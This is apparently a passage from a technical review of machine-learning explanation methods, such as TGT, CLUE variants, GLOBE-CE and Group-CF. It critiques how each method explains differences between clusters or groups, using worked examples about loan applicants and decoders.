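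TGT matched or beat the difference between means at every level of sparsity tested. On the iris data, one feature worked almost as well as all four. Scores fell sharply with fewer than five features on the housing data and fewer than three on the patient data. The largest gain was on the retinal cell data. With 250 genes, TGT was much better at moving cells from Group 3 to Group 17, and its average advantage over all pairs of clusters grew as fewer genes were allowed. However, $\lambda$ was tuned at each level to maximise correctness, one of the scores used in the comparison, while the baseline had nothing to tune and did not use the encoder. The experiments show that using the encoder helps, but they don't compare TGT with other ways of using it.

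Plumb and colleagues also checked whether the explanations made sense. For the irises, TGT relied mostly on petal width, as did a small decision tree trained to predict the species. For a cheap and an expensive cluster of houses, it found a move from city to suburb, with more land zoned for large plots, lower taxes and less access to main roads. TGT also changed a feature derived from the racial make-up of the town. They point out that interpreting a change in this feature requires a measurement that the dataset lacks.

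The medical results are less convincing. In one cluster, 57 per cent of the patients had heart disease, and in another, 88 per cent did. The main difference TGT found between them was that the first consisted of men and the second of women. Plumb and colleagues consider this consistent with heart disease being the leading cause of death in women, but that fact doesn't imply that women are at higher risk than men. In the heart-disease data that Xu and Vreeken used, men had a much higher rate of the disease. For a cluster in which only 21 per cent had the disease, the differences TGT found were less chest pain and more angina during exercise. Plumb and colleagues take this to mean that angina rather than heart disease explains these patients' symptoms, but angina is usually a symptom of heart disease. If such odd results count as agreeing with medical knowledge, then checking for agreement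 is too lenient a test to support the method.

In a stricter test, Plumb and colleagues planted the differences themselves. They copied one cluster, shifted one or two of its features, added a little random variation and put the copy back into the data. In the iris data, for instance, they lowered sepal width by about 0.4. TGT identified the altered features in all three datasets and estimated roughly how much they had changed. Adding the copy hardly affected the explanations for the original clusters. When they retrained the encoder on the enlarged data, TGT still found the planted changes, and the other explanations were broadly similar but somewhat noisier.

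This is the best evidence that TGT can find real differences between clusters. But each planted difference was a fixed shift in one or two features, which is the kind of change TGT is designed to find, and Plumb and colleagues chose the shifts so that the copy would form its own cluster. The test doesn't show what TGT would return if two clusters differed in spread or in how their features vary together. Stability on three small datasets also doesn't mean that TGT would give the same answer with other encoders. Plumb and colleagues expect its explanations to change if a retrained encoder learns a different structure.

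### Did the method find causes?

Plumb and colleagues claim that, on the artificial data, TGT "correctly identifies the causal structure" because it used $x_1$ and $x_2$, which produce the clusters, and left out $x_4$, which only follows $x_1$. The difference between means included $x_4$.

The penalty could have produced this result without any information about causes. Suppose the encoder were linear and one of its outputs were $a x_1 + b x_4$. Between clusters 0 and 1, both features fall by about one, so this output falls by about $a+b$. To produce the same fall alone, $x_1$ would have to change by $(a+b)/a$ and $x_4$ by $(a+b)/b$. The penalty favors the smaller change, which is to the feature with the larger weight, just as it favored debt over income in the loan example. If $b$ were larger than $a$, TGT would keep $x_4$ and drop $x_1$. Since the two features are nearly identical, an autoencoder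 can rebuild its inputs about equally well from either one, and which gets the larger weight may depend on chance during training.

Statisticians know this problem from the lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that when two features are equally good proxies for a hidden feature that matters, the lasso tends to select either with equal probability. According to *A Stable Lasso* (2025), the lasso may also fail to distinguish an irrelevant variable from relevant ones that are highly correlated with it. TGT chooses between near-copies in a similar way, although it isn't a regression.

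The absence of $x_4$ from TGT's explanation also does not show that the encoder ignored it. Plumb and colleagues trained a classifier on the latent code and applied Integrated Gradients, which measures how much each feature contributes to a prediction. They found that $x_4$ was significant. A feature can therefore affect the encoder but be missing from TGT's explanation if another feature is enough to move the points.

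Reading the result causally raises a further problem. In these data, $x_1$ causes $x_4$, so actually lowering $x_1$ by one would lower $x_4$ as well. The outcome would resemble the baseline difference between means, which lowers both. TGT lowers only $x_1$, which creates a point with $x_1$ near zero and $x_4$ near one, a combination that never occurs in the data. The baseline therefore describes what would happen more accurately, although TGT lists fewer features.

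Effects can be more useful than causes in a short explanation. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *ACE*, present a later method for explaining clusters of cells. They simulated 20 causal genes, 100 dependent genes and 100 irrelevant ones. Each dependent gene was a weighted sum of one to ten causal genes, plus noise. They measured how well a short list of genes reproduced each cell's nearest neighbours. Fewer than 20 of their method's top-ranked genes did better than all 20 causal genes, and they concluded that some dependent genes are more informative than individual causal ones. This is plausible, since a gene that combines several causes carries information about all of them. A penalty on the number or size of changes would then favour effects over causes.

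One could test the causal claim properly by training the autoencoder many times on the artificial data and counting how often TGT kept $x_4$ instead of $x_1$. If the choice varied between runs, it would reflect the training run rather than the causal structure.

### Why is this point here and not there?

The same kind of search can explain a single point on a map. Artelt, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *Why Here and Not There?*, ask what would have to change about an input for the encoder to place it at a different location. For an autoencoder, they choose a location $z'$ and look for the altered input $x'$ that minimises

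$$\lVert x-x'\rVert_1+C\,\lVert r(x')-z'\rVert_2,$$

where $C$ is the weight on reaching the location. They call the results contrasting explanations. Unlike TGT, this gives each point its own change, so a difference in spread between clusters is no obstacle, but the changes may have little in common.

Artelt and colleagues' algorithm handles features that can substitute for each other, such as $x_1$ and $x_4$. After finding one explanation, it excludes the features that explanation used and searches again, which produces several explanations with little or no overlap. On Plumb and colleagues' artificial data, excluding $x_1$ would force the search to try $x_4$, and a reader would see whether either feature could explain the difference between the clusters.

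In one example, a simulated fault in one pressure sensor of a 29-sensor water network made some measurements appear far from the rest on the map. For one of these outliers, the changes needed to reach each normal point were computed and added up for each sensor. The faulty sensor had the largest total.

Their broader experiments were less successful. They altered three random features of an input, encoded the altered version, and generated three explanations of how to get from the original location to the new one. On breast-cancer data with 30 features, using an autoencoder and adding a constant to the three features, the explanations included only 13 per cent of the altered features. Each explanation changed about 4 per cent of all the features. If the 13 per cent counts all three explanations together, choosing features at random would have done about as well. The results on their other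 two datasets follow the same pattern, even though the features in one of them are independent. An explanation can therefore move an input to the right location in the representation without using the features that actually changed. Plumb and colleagues' planted differences were easier to find, perhaps because they affected whole clusters and were large enough to separate the clusters clearly.

Artelt and colleagues don't guarantee that the altered inputs are plausible, and they leave it to future work to test whether people find the explanations useful.

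### Other comparisons between clusters

An analyst who cares about the data more than the encoder may not need TGT. Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, compare two groups by moving one set of points onto the other. The simplest move shifts every point by the difference between the means, and keeping only the largest entries of that difference gives the thresholded baseline that failed on the retinal cells. They score a move by the share of the squared distance between the groups that it removes, where the points are paired to make the total squared distance as small as possible. On this score, adding £16,000 to the three incomes in the earlier example explains 98 per cent of the difference, although target coverage is only 60 per cent. The score is high because most of the distance comes from the difference in averages, and the rest comes from a difference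 in spread.

When no single shift can match two groups, Kulinski and Inouye pair each point with a counterpart in the other group, cluster the pairs and give each cluster its own shift. They used this method to compare men and women in US census data. Overall, women had a 20 per cent lower chance of earning more than $50,000. In one of the four clusters, which contained middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, nearly 100 per cent of the men earned more than that, compared with 38 per cent of the women. Some of this gap may come from the grouping, because income was one of the features used to form the clusters. Kulinski and Inouye also warn against reading such shifts as causal.

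*ACE* keeps the encoder but rewrites the clustering step as a small neural network, an idea from *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations* (2019). It then searches for the smallest change to a cell that makes its membership of the new cluster stronger than its membership of the old one by a fixed margin. The search can stop soon after the cell crosses the border between the clusters, whereas TGT aims for the centre of the new cluster. This difference matters more when the question is about a classifier's decision boundary. When the clusters come from *k*-means, which assigns each point to the nearest centre, and nobody needs to trace the change back through an encoder, the search is unnecessary because *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering* (2025) computes the closest point in another cluster directly.

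*VERA* (2024) describes regions of a two-dimensional map by the features that set them apart, instead of moving points across the map. It argues that a single explanation for the whole map is unsuitable when the encoder is strongly curved. This is also a concern for TGT, since the same change to the inputs may move points in different directions depending on where they start.

Lu and colleagues compared *ACE* with TGT and five other methods on 2,638 blood cells. They describe TGT as limited to linear encoders, but Plumb and colleagues assumed a linear encoder only while deriving the loss and used a neural network in their experiments. The comparison may therefore understate what TGT can do. For CD4 T cells, a type of immune cell, Lu and colleagues took each method's 18 highest-ranked genes out of 1,838. No gene appeared on all seven lists. Of *ACE*'s 18 genes, 15 were less active in these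 cells than in others, so a biologist looking only for unusually active genes would have missed them.

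## Can one step in a latent space explain a whole group?

TGT and *ACE* change the features directly, whereas other methods change the latent code and decode the result. If one latent step worked for a whole group, an analyst could store it as a short vector and apply it to new members with almost no computation. But readers can't interpret a latent vector, so whether the step explains the group depends on what it decodes to for each member.

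### From one uncertain input to an uncertain group

The shared latent step grew out of research on uncertainty. Some classifiers, such as Bayesian neural networks, estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. A common measure is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which for two classes is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99 per cent. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) look for a change to an input that would make such a classifier's prediction less uncertain. The result is a counterfactual explanation in which the desired output is a confident prediction of any class.

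Their method, CLUE, searches for a suitable latent code. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, write its objective as

$$\mathcal L(z)=H(g(z))+\lambda_x\lVert g(z)-x_0\rVert_1+\lambda_y\,d_y\big(f(g(z)),f(x_0)\big),$$

where $x_0$ is the uncertain input, $g$ is the decoder, $f$ is the classifier and $H$ is its uncertainty. The second term is the size of the change to the input, and the third is the change in the prediction. Suppose $\lambda_x$ is 0.03, a value used in their experiments, and $\lambda_y$ is zero. A counterfactual with an uncertainty of 0.1 at a distance of 30 then costs 1.0, while one with an uncertainty of 0.4 at a distance of 10 costs 0.7. CLUE prefers the second, which is less certain but much closer to the original. In a user study, Antorán and colleagues found that people predicted a model's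 behaviour better after seeing these explanations.

In *δ-CLUE* (2021), Ley, Bhatt and Weller keep the search within a ball of radius $\delta$ around the original code $z_0$:

$$\min_{z:\ \lVert z-z_0\rVert_2\le\delta}\ \mathcal L(z).$$

The algorithm runs this search from many random codes inside the ball, and pulls a code back to the surface whenever a step takes it outside. Ley, Bhatt and Weller tried it on the eight most uncertain test digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 100 searches per digit and radii from 0.5 to 3.5. Solutions in larger balls were more certain and included a greater variety of digits, but were also further from the original. One ambiguous digit could become either a clear 7 or a clear 9. With a small radius, nearly all the solutions were on the surface of the ball, so $\delta$ largely determined how far the code moved. Many solutions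 were near-duplicates. A variant called ∇-CLUE adds a reward for diversity and achieves the same variety with fewer solutions.

The ball is a region of the latent space, but δ-CLUE doesn't explain the other inputs inside it. It gives many answers for one input, whereas a group explanation needs one answer for many inputs. GLAM-CLUE, which Ley, Bhatt and Weller propose for this purpose, learns a single translation $\theta$ from an uncertain group to a certain one by minimising

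$$\lambda_\theta\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\frac{1}{|Z_u|}\sum_{z\in Z_u}\ \min_{x\in X_c}\ \lVert g(z+\theta)-x\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $Z_u$ contains the latent codes of the uncertain group and $X_c$ contains the certain inputs. The first term keeps the translation small, and the second moves each decoded point towards the nearest certain input. Unlike TGT, GLAM-CLUE does not require the reverse change to be the opposite of $\theta$.

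The classifier only sorts the inputs into certain and uncertain groups beforehand and does not appear in this objective. A translation can therefore do well on the objective without making the classifier certain, so one has to check by running the classifier on the decoded inputs.

### What the GLAM-CLUE experiments showed

In the main experiment, from 2021, GLAM-CLUE learned to turn uncertain 4s from MNIST into certain 4s. CLUE took 4.68 seconds per explanation. GLAM-CLUE took 0.0238 seconds, after 17.6 seconds of training, so its total time is lower from the fourth explanation onward. GLAM-CLUE is faster because it doesn't run a separate search for each input, but simpler methods avoid that search too. Adding the difference between the group averages, or returning the nearest certain training example, took between 0.0236 and 0.0306 seconds.

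GLAM-CLUE's main advantage over these baselines was that it reached low uncertainty while moving the digits less. It worked best when trained on CLUE counterfactuals rather than on ordinary low-uncertainty 4s, but this requires running CLUE, the slower method, first. If the training used 100 CLUE counterfactuals, GLAM-CLUE would start saving time only at about the 105th new explanation.

The classifier still labelled 98 per cent of GLAM-CLUE's altered digits as 4s, compared with 87 per cent of CLUE's. GLAM-CLUE had an advantage in this comparison because it learned to produce 4s, while CLUE was free to turn an ambiguous 4 into a confident 9. CLUE took about 220 seconds to process all the uncertain 4s in the test set, which implies about 47 images. If the percentages refer to those images, the gap is only about five digits.

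Ley, Bhatt and Weller also tested GLAM-CLUE on credit data, where it was 186 times faster than CLUE. They did not test whether people understand its explanations, and they left larger images, such as photographs of faces, to future work. They drew an example of a group that no single translation fits and suggested splitting such groups, but did not measure how GLAM-CLUE performs on them. This problem arose in early trials on synthetic images of symbols, where some symbols in a class were dark on a light background and others were light on a dark background. The two kinds largely cancelled out in the average, so adding the difference between group averages gave almost incoherent images.

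### The same step can decode to different changes

Even if one latent step works for every member of a group, it may not give a single explanation that people can read. In the invented lender's latent space, the decoder traces a straight line, so a step of 0.1 raises income by £3,000 and cuts debt by £1,250 for every applicant. Neural-network decoders are usually curved, so the same step may produce different changes for different people.

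Take a decoder that turns a code $z$ into two features, $g(z)=(z,z^2)$, and add 1 to the code.

| Starting code | Features before | Features after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−2, 4) | (−1, 1) | (1, −3) |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (2, 4) | (3, 9) | (1, 5) |

The latent step is the same in every row, but the second feature changes by $2z+1$, which depends on the starting code. For a group with codes of 0 and 2, the average change is (1, 3), which is wrong for both members. For a group with codes of −2 and 1, the average change in the second feature is zero, which suggests that the feature stays the same, but it falls by 3 for the first member and rises by 3 for the second.

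The step's effect on the classifier's decision can also vary. If a classifier approves anyone whose second feature is at least 4.5, the step leads to approval for the member who starts at 2 but not for the one who starts at 0.

For a small step $\delta$, the change in the features is approximately $J(z)\,\delta$, where $J(z)$ is the matrix of the decoder's slopes at $z$. One feature change describes the whole group only if $J(z)\,\delta$ is nearly the same at every member's starting point and along the path of the step. The decoder may curve outside the group's region, so a step that is hard to describe for all applicants may be easy to describe for a compact cluster of them.

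### One direction for a whole set of faces

In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) look for a single latent direction that flips a classifier's decision across an entire set of images. They use a diffusion autoencoder, which generates images by gradually removing noise. It represents each image by a short code, typically of 512 numbers, and a noise map. The code records most of the content, while the noise map records small details, such as the arrangement of individual hairs in a photograph of a face. Their method changes the code and leaves the noise map as it is.

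The method finds the direction from one source image. It adds random changes to the image's code, decodes the results, and records the classifier's score for each new image and how different it looks from the original. A small network then learns to predict both numbers from the code, and its gradient gives a direction $d$ that should change the decision while altering the image as little as possible. This requires only the classifier's outputs. The method reuses $d$ for every other image but chooses a separate step length for each. For an image with code $z$, it decodes $z+\alpha d$ for a range of values of $\alpha$ and keeps the one that best balances the score against the visible change.

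Coverage (the paper's "flip rate") was 96.0 per cent for age on both CelebA and CelebA-HQ, two sets of celebrity photographs. For smiling, it was 97.2 per cent on CelebA and 97.5 per cent on CelebA-HQ. On the chest X-rays of CheXpert, it ranged from 74.7 per cent for lung lesions to 91.4 per cent for lung opacity. These rates are high given that each direction was found from a single image.

However, the visible changes varied. Moving along the age direction altered the skin and mouth of one woman but mainly the upper lip of two men. Sobieski and Biecek suggest that the classifier may associate moustaches with older men, and say it is hard to name one attribute that the direction changes in every image. They also averaged the size of the change at each pixel over many faces, which highlighted the eyebrows, the mouth area and one side of the chin. This average shows where the images changed,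 but not whether a moustache appeared or disappeared, and it combines changes to men and women.

The direction isn't unique. Sobieski and Biecek repeated the search for age from five source images and tested each resulting direction on 128 images. Coverage averaged 96.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.8, but the directions changed the faces in visibly different ways. High coverage therefore doesn't show that a direction is the only explanation of the classifier's decisions, or even the main one. Auditors who found different directions might disagree about whether the classifier relies more on skin or on the eyes.

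The decoder can also introduce changes that don't affect the decision. In one example, removing a smile slightly altered a hair clip. To find which changes matter, Sobieski and Biecek track the classifier's score and each pixel's value along the path from the original image to the altered one. They divide the change in score by the change in the pixel at each stage, average these ratios and multiply the average by the pixel's total change. In their example, this emphasised the teeth and the tip of the nose.

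But all the pixels change together, so the calculation can't isolate any one pixel's effect. If two pixels each change at a steady rate, the formula gives them attributions of the same size, even if the classifier ignores one of them. A more direct test would be to restore the original hair clip in the altered image and run the classifier again.

### Steps with a known effect on the classifier

Sobieski and Biecek have to search for each image's step length because they don't know how the classifier's score depends on the code. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, avoid this search by training the classifier together with the encoder and decoder. The resulting model can explain its own decisions, but not those of a classifier that is already deployed.

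Each class has a prototype, which is the centre of that class in the latent space. To generate explanations, the model assumes that the codes of every class have the same spread. For two classes, the classifier then reduces to

$$s(z)=w^Tz+b,$$

where $s$ is the logarithm of the odds of the desired class. A latent step $v$ changes this score by $w^Tv$, regardless of the starting code. To reach a requested score $t$ by moving in direction $u$, one uses the code

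$$z'=z+\frac{t-w^Tz-b}{w^Tu}\,u.$$

A score of zero means the two classes are equally likely. Haselhoff and colleagues offer two directions for the step. A "local" step takes the shortest path to the requested score, and one version adjusts distances for the spread of the codes. A "global" step moves toward the prototype of the desired class.

For example, suppose the prototypes are at (1, 0.5) for the desired class and (−1, −0.5) for the other class, and the score is $2z_1+z_2$. Two images with codes (−1.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −1.5) both score −2.5, which gives the desired class a probability of about 8 per cent. The shortest step to a score of zero is (1, 0.5) for both images. The global method moves both images towards the desired class's prototype instead, so the step that reaches a score of zero is (1.25, 0) for the first image and (0.75, 1) for the second.

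The effect of a step is known for latent codes, but a user gives the model an image. The encoder must re-encode the decoder's altered image and may not return the same code. Haselhoff and colleagues added a training penalty to reduce this mismatch. They then requested probabilities from 5 to 95 per cent and compared them with the model's actual predictions, using the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST and smiling faces from CelebA. The typical errors below are square roots of their mean squared errors. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, so a lower value means more realistic images. The local results are for the version that adjusts for spread.

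| Images | Step | Typical error (percentage points) | FID | Squared distance from original (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | local | 9 | 90 | 4.10 |
| Digits | global | 7 | 125 | 6.23 |
| Faces | local | 19 | 86 | 0.92 |
| Faces | global | 14 | 129 | 5.81 |

An error of 19 percentage points is large for a step with an exact formula, and it comes entirely from decoding and re-encoding the image. Steps towards the prototype were more accurate, but they produced less realistic images and changed the faces much more.

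The prototypes for smiling looked female, which Haselhoff and colleagues interpret as a sign of possible gender bias that their local counterfactuals did not reveal. The model was correct for 89.9 per cent of men and 91.1 per cent of women, but this gap is weak evidence of bias because the figure for men had a standard deviation of 1.37 points across four training runs. The appearance of the prototypes is also hard to interpret because the weights $w$ depend on the difference between the two prototypes. If both look equally female, that shared trait largely cancels out. A step towards the smiling prototype could then make a man's face look more feminine, even though that change has little effect on the classifier's score.

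### Moving towards the centre of a cluster

Moving inputs towards a shared point in latent space can also explain an existing classifier. In *Counterfactual Explanation via Search in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space*, Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023) train an autoencoder on the classifier's predictions so that the codes of each predicted class form one Gaussian cluster. They then move an input's code in a straight line towards the centre of the desired class until the prediction changes. A second code, which stores properties unrelated to the class, such as the slant of a handwritten stroke, stays fixed.

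Validity was 89.5 per cent for turning 1s into 7s, 90.3 per cent on the Adult census data and 92.1 per cent on Lending Club loans. Gradient descent in a latent space reached 77.9, 84.2 and 76.3 per cent, and took at least 1.5 seconds per counterfactual, compared with less than 0.01 seconds. But on the loans, Zhao and colleagues' counterfactuals were more than twice as far from the original inputs.

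Using one centre for each class also treats everyone in that class as variations on a single type. Approved applicants might include both high earners with large debts and modest earners with none, and the average of the two may be a poor target. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, therefore give each class several clusters. Their method, LAPACE, draws a straight path from the input's code $z_x$ to the centre $z_c$ of every cluster in the desired class:

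$$z_\tau=(1-\tau)z_x+\tau z_c,\qquad 0\le\tau\le1.$$

It decodes points along each path and runs the classifier on them. The first point with the desired prediction is usually closest to the original input, and the last is the decoded centre. A user can choose any point in between. On MNIST, three centres for the digit 7 showed different ways of writing it, including one with a dash through the stem. That example used the true labels instead of a classifier's predictions, so it describes handwriting rather than a model's behaviour.

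The main experiments did use model predictions. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network on each of four tabular datasets about credit, wine, income and criminal reoffending. They gave each class five clusters and explained 100 inputs in each of five repeats. The original classifiers assigned every decoded centre to the correct class, so LAPACE always found a valid counterfactual. It also had the best plausibility scores of the methods tested, though two nearest-neighbour methods produced counterfactuals closer to the original inputs.

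The decoded centres remained valid when Jiang, Leofante and colleagues retrained the classifiers 20 times on different selections of the data, which is useful for an applicant whose lender may update its model. The centres also did not change when they added small amounts of noise to the input. This is true by design, because the centres are the same for every input, so it is not evidence that the advice suits the applicant. A refused student and a refused retiree would both get the same five typical approved customers as their final destinations.

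The clusters also fit some datasets much better than others. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues compared classifiers trained on artificial records generated from the latent space with classifiers trained on real records. Training on the artificial records lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on the wine and credit data, but by about 13 points on the income data, which has more categorical features. So the centres can be valid examples of their classes even when the clusters miss much of the structure in the data.

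LAPACE explains one input at a time. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues suggest that future work could use the same clusters to derive region-based explanations of whole subgroups. However, a single piece of advice for everyone in a refused cluster might not fit its members, even if it is derived in the obvious way, by decoding the path from that cluster's centre to the centre of an approved one. Suppose the decoder is $g(z)=(z,z^2)$ and the destination is $z=4$, which has features (4, 16). A member starting at $z=0$ must change by (4, 16) and a member starting at $z=2$ by (2, 12), but the path from the cluster's centre at $z=1$ gives a change of (3, 15).

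### What to report with a latent step

An analyst should first state what the members of the group share. GLAM-CLUE gives them the same translation, Sobieski and Biecek's method gives them the same direction, and LAPACE gives them the same set of destinations. Even so, their features may change in different ways. "Earn £3,000 more" accurately describes a latent step only if the step decodes to roughly that change for everyone, whereas "become more like this typical approved customer" can be accurate even when each applicant has to change something different.

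To show whether members share the same change in features, the analyst should decode the step for every member and report the range of changes in each feature and the share of members for whom it rises or falls. The analyst can also calculate what fraction of the total squared change remains after subtracting the average change from each member's change. Zero means that one description fits everybody. In the earlier example, the figure is 29 per cent for members who start at 0 and 2, and 90 per cent for those who start at −2 and 1. This figure is meaningful only if the features have comparable scales.

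The analyst must also separate the effect of the step from the errors of the autoencoder. Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, but the decoder reconstructs their income as £31,000 and their debt as £9,000. After the step, the decoded applicant earns £36,000 and owes £7,000. Compared with the real applicant, income has risen by £6,000 and debt has fallen by £3,000, but the step accounts for only £5,000 of the rise and £2,000 of the fall.

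Such errors can affect the classifier too. When Ley, Bhatt and Weller used shorter latent codes, the altered digits became blurrier and the classifier's uncertainty about them fell. Part of that fall may come from the decoder smoothing the image. Reporting the classifier's output for the original input, its unaltered reconstruction and the altered version would show any such effect.

The analyst should measure coverage on group members that they did not use to find the step, by decoding the members' altered codes and running the classifier on the results. If each member has its own step length, the report should include the range of lengths. The analyst should also repeat the search from another source image or training run and report whether the coverage and the visible changes stay the same.

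If the decoded changes differ across the group, splitting it may help. With the decoder $g(z)=(z,z^2)$, a step of 1 lowers the second feature for codes below −0.5 and raises it for codes above −0.5. Splitting the group at −0.5 lets the analyst tell each subgroup whether the second feature goes up or down, although the amount still varies from member to member.

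## How is a shared change found directly in the input features?

A latent step has to be decoded into feature changes before anyone can read it, and those changes may differ between members of a group. Searching for the shared change directly in the features avoids both problems. "Earn £3,000 more" means the same for every applicant, and an analyst can test it by running the altered applications through the model. But applicants differ in how far they are from approval, so any fixed amount will be too much for some and too little for others.

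Suppose three applicants need their incomes to rise by £1,000, £2,000 and £6,000 to qualify. If all three must have the same rise, £6,000 is enough for everyone, but £2,000 is enough for only two. If they share only the direction of the change (earning more) and each income rises only as much as necessary, all three qualify with an average rise of £3,000.

| Applicants covered | Fixed rise (£000) | Average if amounts vary (£000) |
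|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 of 3 | 6 | 3 |

These averages include only the applicants whose decision changes, as do the costs in the main papers on group methods. A method can therefore have a low average cost because it leaves out the applicants whose decisions are hardest to change, so its cost means little without its coverage.

### One direction with many lengths

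GLOBE-CE, the method of Ley and colleagues, draws many random changes of equal cost, applies each one to the whole group and runs the model on the results. It takes the change that alters the most decisions as the group's shared direction. It then multiplies this change by a range of scalars, 1,000 by default, and records for each member the smallest scalar that gives the desired output. If the user asks for several directions, it picks them so that together they cover as many members as possible.

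The search needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any classifier. It also looks for the classifier's decision boundary, whereas TGT and GLAM-CLUE move points towards other points in the data. The user can choose a point on a curve of coverage against average cost instead of setting a weight between the two in advance. Ley and colleagues want high coverage and the lowest possible costs partly because a poor search could make an unbiased model look biased.

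The algorithm can miss the better direction because it compares directions at a single cost. Suppose that a rise in income with a cost of 2 is enough for six out of ten applicants to qualify, and a cut in debt with the same cost is enough for five. The algorithm picks income, even if the other four could never qualify through income alone and a slightly larger cut in debt would be enough for all ten.

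### Adding numbers to categories

Lengths are harder to interpret when a feature is a category, such as type of housing. Models usually store a category as a list of zeros with a single 1, so an applicant in the third of three categories has the code (0, 0, 1). GLOBE-CE adds a change to this code, then assigns the applicant to the category with the largest entry.

Suppose the change $\delta=(0.2,\,0.9,\,-0.3)$ is multiplied by a scalar $k$ and added to each applicant's category vector. An applicant in category 3 ends up with $(0.2k,\,0.9k,\,1-0.3k)$ and moves to category 2 when $0.9k>1-0.3k$, or when $k$ exceeds 0.83. An applicant in category 1 ends up with $(1+0.2k,\,0.9k,\,-0.3k)$ and moves to category 2 when $k$ exceeds 1.43. An applicant already in category 2 stays there.

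In general, Ley and colleagues prove that category $i$ changes once

$$k>\frac{1}{\delta_{\max}-\delta_i},$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest entry of $\delta$, and that it always changes to the category with that entry. A vector of decimals is therefore equivalent to a short list of rules, and a larger $k$ only adds rules to the list. Here the list is "if 3, then 2" followed by "if 1, then 2".

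In an example from German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the first three rules moved people to the fourth category of account status. This was enough to reverse the model's decision for 81.2 per cent of the applicants it had refused. Two more rules, about telephone and employment, raised that share to 93.9 per cent. The average size of the change was 1.12, where changing one category counts as 1.

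Because every category moves to the same one, a single direction can't turn tenants into homeowners and homeowners into tenants. It can still work for both groups, though. The lender described earlier refuses salaried tenants and self-employed homeowners but approves everyone else. A direction towards both home ownership and salaried work turns all the refused applicants into salaried homeowners, who get the loan. This doesn't contradict Amgoud and Cooper's proof, because the proof requires an explanation to contain only values that the applicant lacks, and each refused applicant here already has one of the two values.

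### Coverage, cost and running time

Ley and colleagues tested GLOBE-CE on four datasets, three about credit and one, COMPAS, about reoffending. They trained three types of model on each and treated everyone with an unwanted prediction as one group. They divided the range of each numerical feature into ten intervals and assigned a cost of 1 to moving one interval or changing a category. They capped the cost of any change at 10.

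They compared it with AReS, which searches for a small set of if-then rules, and with Fast AReS, their own faster version of AReS. Each cell in the table gives the coverage, average cost and running time for the neural networks.

| Dataset | Fast AReS | GLOBE-CE, one direction | GLOBE-CE, three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 64%, 1.45, 32 s | 66%, 1.53, 7 s | 70%, 1.46, 9 s |
| German Credit | 72%, 1.43, 13 s | 85%, 1.2, 2 s | 90%, 1.1, 3 s |
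| Default Credit | 99.8%, 4.2, 37 s | 98.5%, 1.3, 4 s | 100%, 1.1, 8 s |
| HELOC | 52%, 5.5, 109 s | 93%, 4.3, 5 s | 95%, 3.8, 5 s |

The original AReS covered 5.4 per cent of the HELOC group in 9,999 seconds. GLOBE-CE with one direction took at most 10 seconds on each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and was always faster than Fast AReS. It had higher coverage than Fast AReS on nine of the combinations with one direction, and on all 12 with three.

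One direction isn't always enough. For XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, one direction covered 58 per cent of the HELOC group and three covered 80 per cent. Ley and colleagues attribute moderate coverage to models where no change within the cost limit leads to a better decision, but that can't explain why three directions covered more people than one. On German Credit, also with XGBoost, three directions covered fewer people than one, 83 per cent against 95. Adding directions to a good one can't lower coverage, so this difference probably comes from the random sampling. If so, gaps of a few points elsewhere in the results may also be noise.

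### What members can share

GLOBE-CE has the members of a subgroup share a direction of change, but other methods have them share something else. We can compare the options using applicants A to E, whom the lender refused and who need income rises of between £3,000 and £15,000. Each option below gets all five approved. Distances are scaled as before, so £10,000 of income or £4,000 of debt counts as 1.

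| What they share | What happens to the five applicants | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| a direction | each earns more, by £3,000 to £15,000 | 0.94 |
| a vector | each earns £15,000 more | 1.50 |
| a target value | each earns £54,000 | 1.90 |
| one finished counterfactual | each earns £40,000 and owes about £6,670 | 1.65 |
| two finished counterfactuals | B and D earn £36,000 and owe £4,000; A, C and E earn £45,000 and owe £10,000 | 1.14 |

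The £54,000 target is easy to remember, but it is that high only because C owes so much. The single finished counterfactual requires the smallest change possible, yet it would have E take a pay cut and D borrow more. It is more useful as a description of a customer who just qualifies than as advice.

The direction requires the least change here because the same kind of change suits every applicant. In other cases, applicants may need different kinds of change. If one can qualify only by earning £2,000 more and another only by owing £2,000 less, a single direction must include both changes, so each applicant makes one change that doesn't help them.

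### The same target values for five similar cases

In Group-CF, the algorithm of Warren and colleagues, members share target values. For each group of five neighbours, it works in four steps:

1. It computes a separate counterfactual for each of the five with DiCE, a standard method, and finds the features that these counterfactuals change most often. In their example, from census data on income, these are education and weekly hours.
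2. It draws pairs of values for these features from real people in the other class, such as a bachelor's degree and 50 hours.
3. It substitutes each pair into all five inputs and runs the model.
4. It keeps the pair that changes the most predictions.

The five people end up with the same education and hours but keep their own age, occupation and other features. Their changes therefore differ, with Tom going from 43 hours to 50 and Joe from 22 to 50. Since the new education and hours come from the same real person, the algorithm avoids pairing values that never occur together, although the pair may still be odd for someone of Joe's age or occupation.

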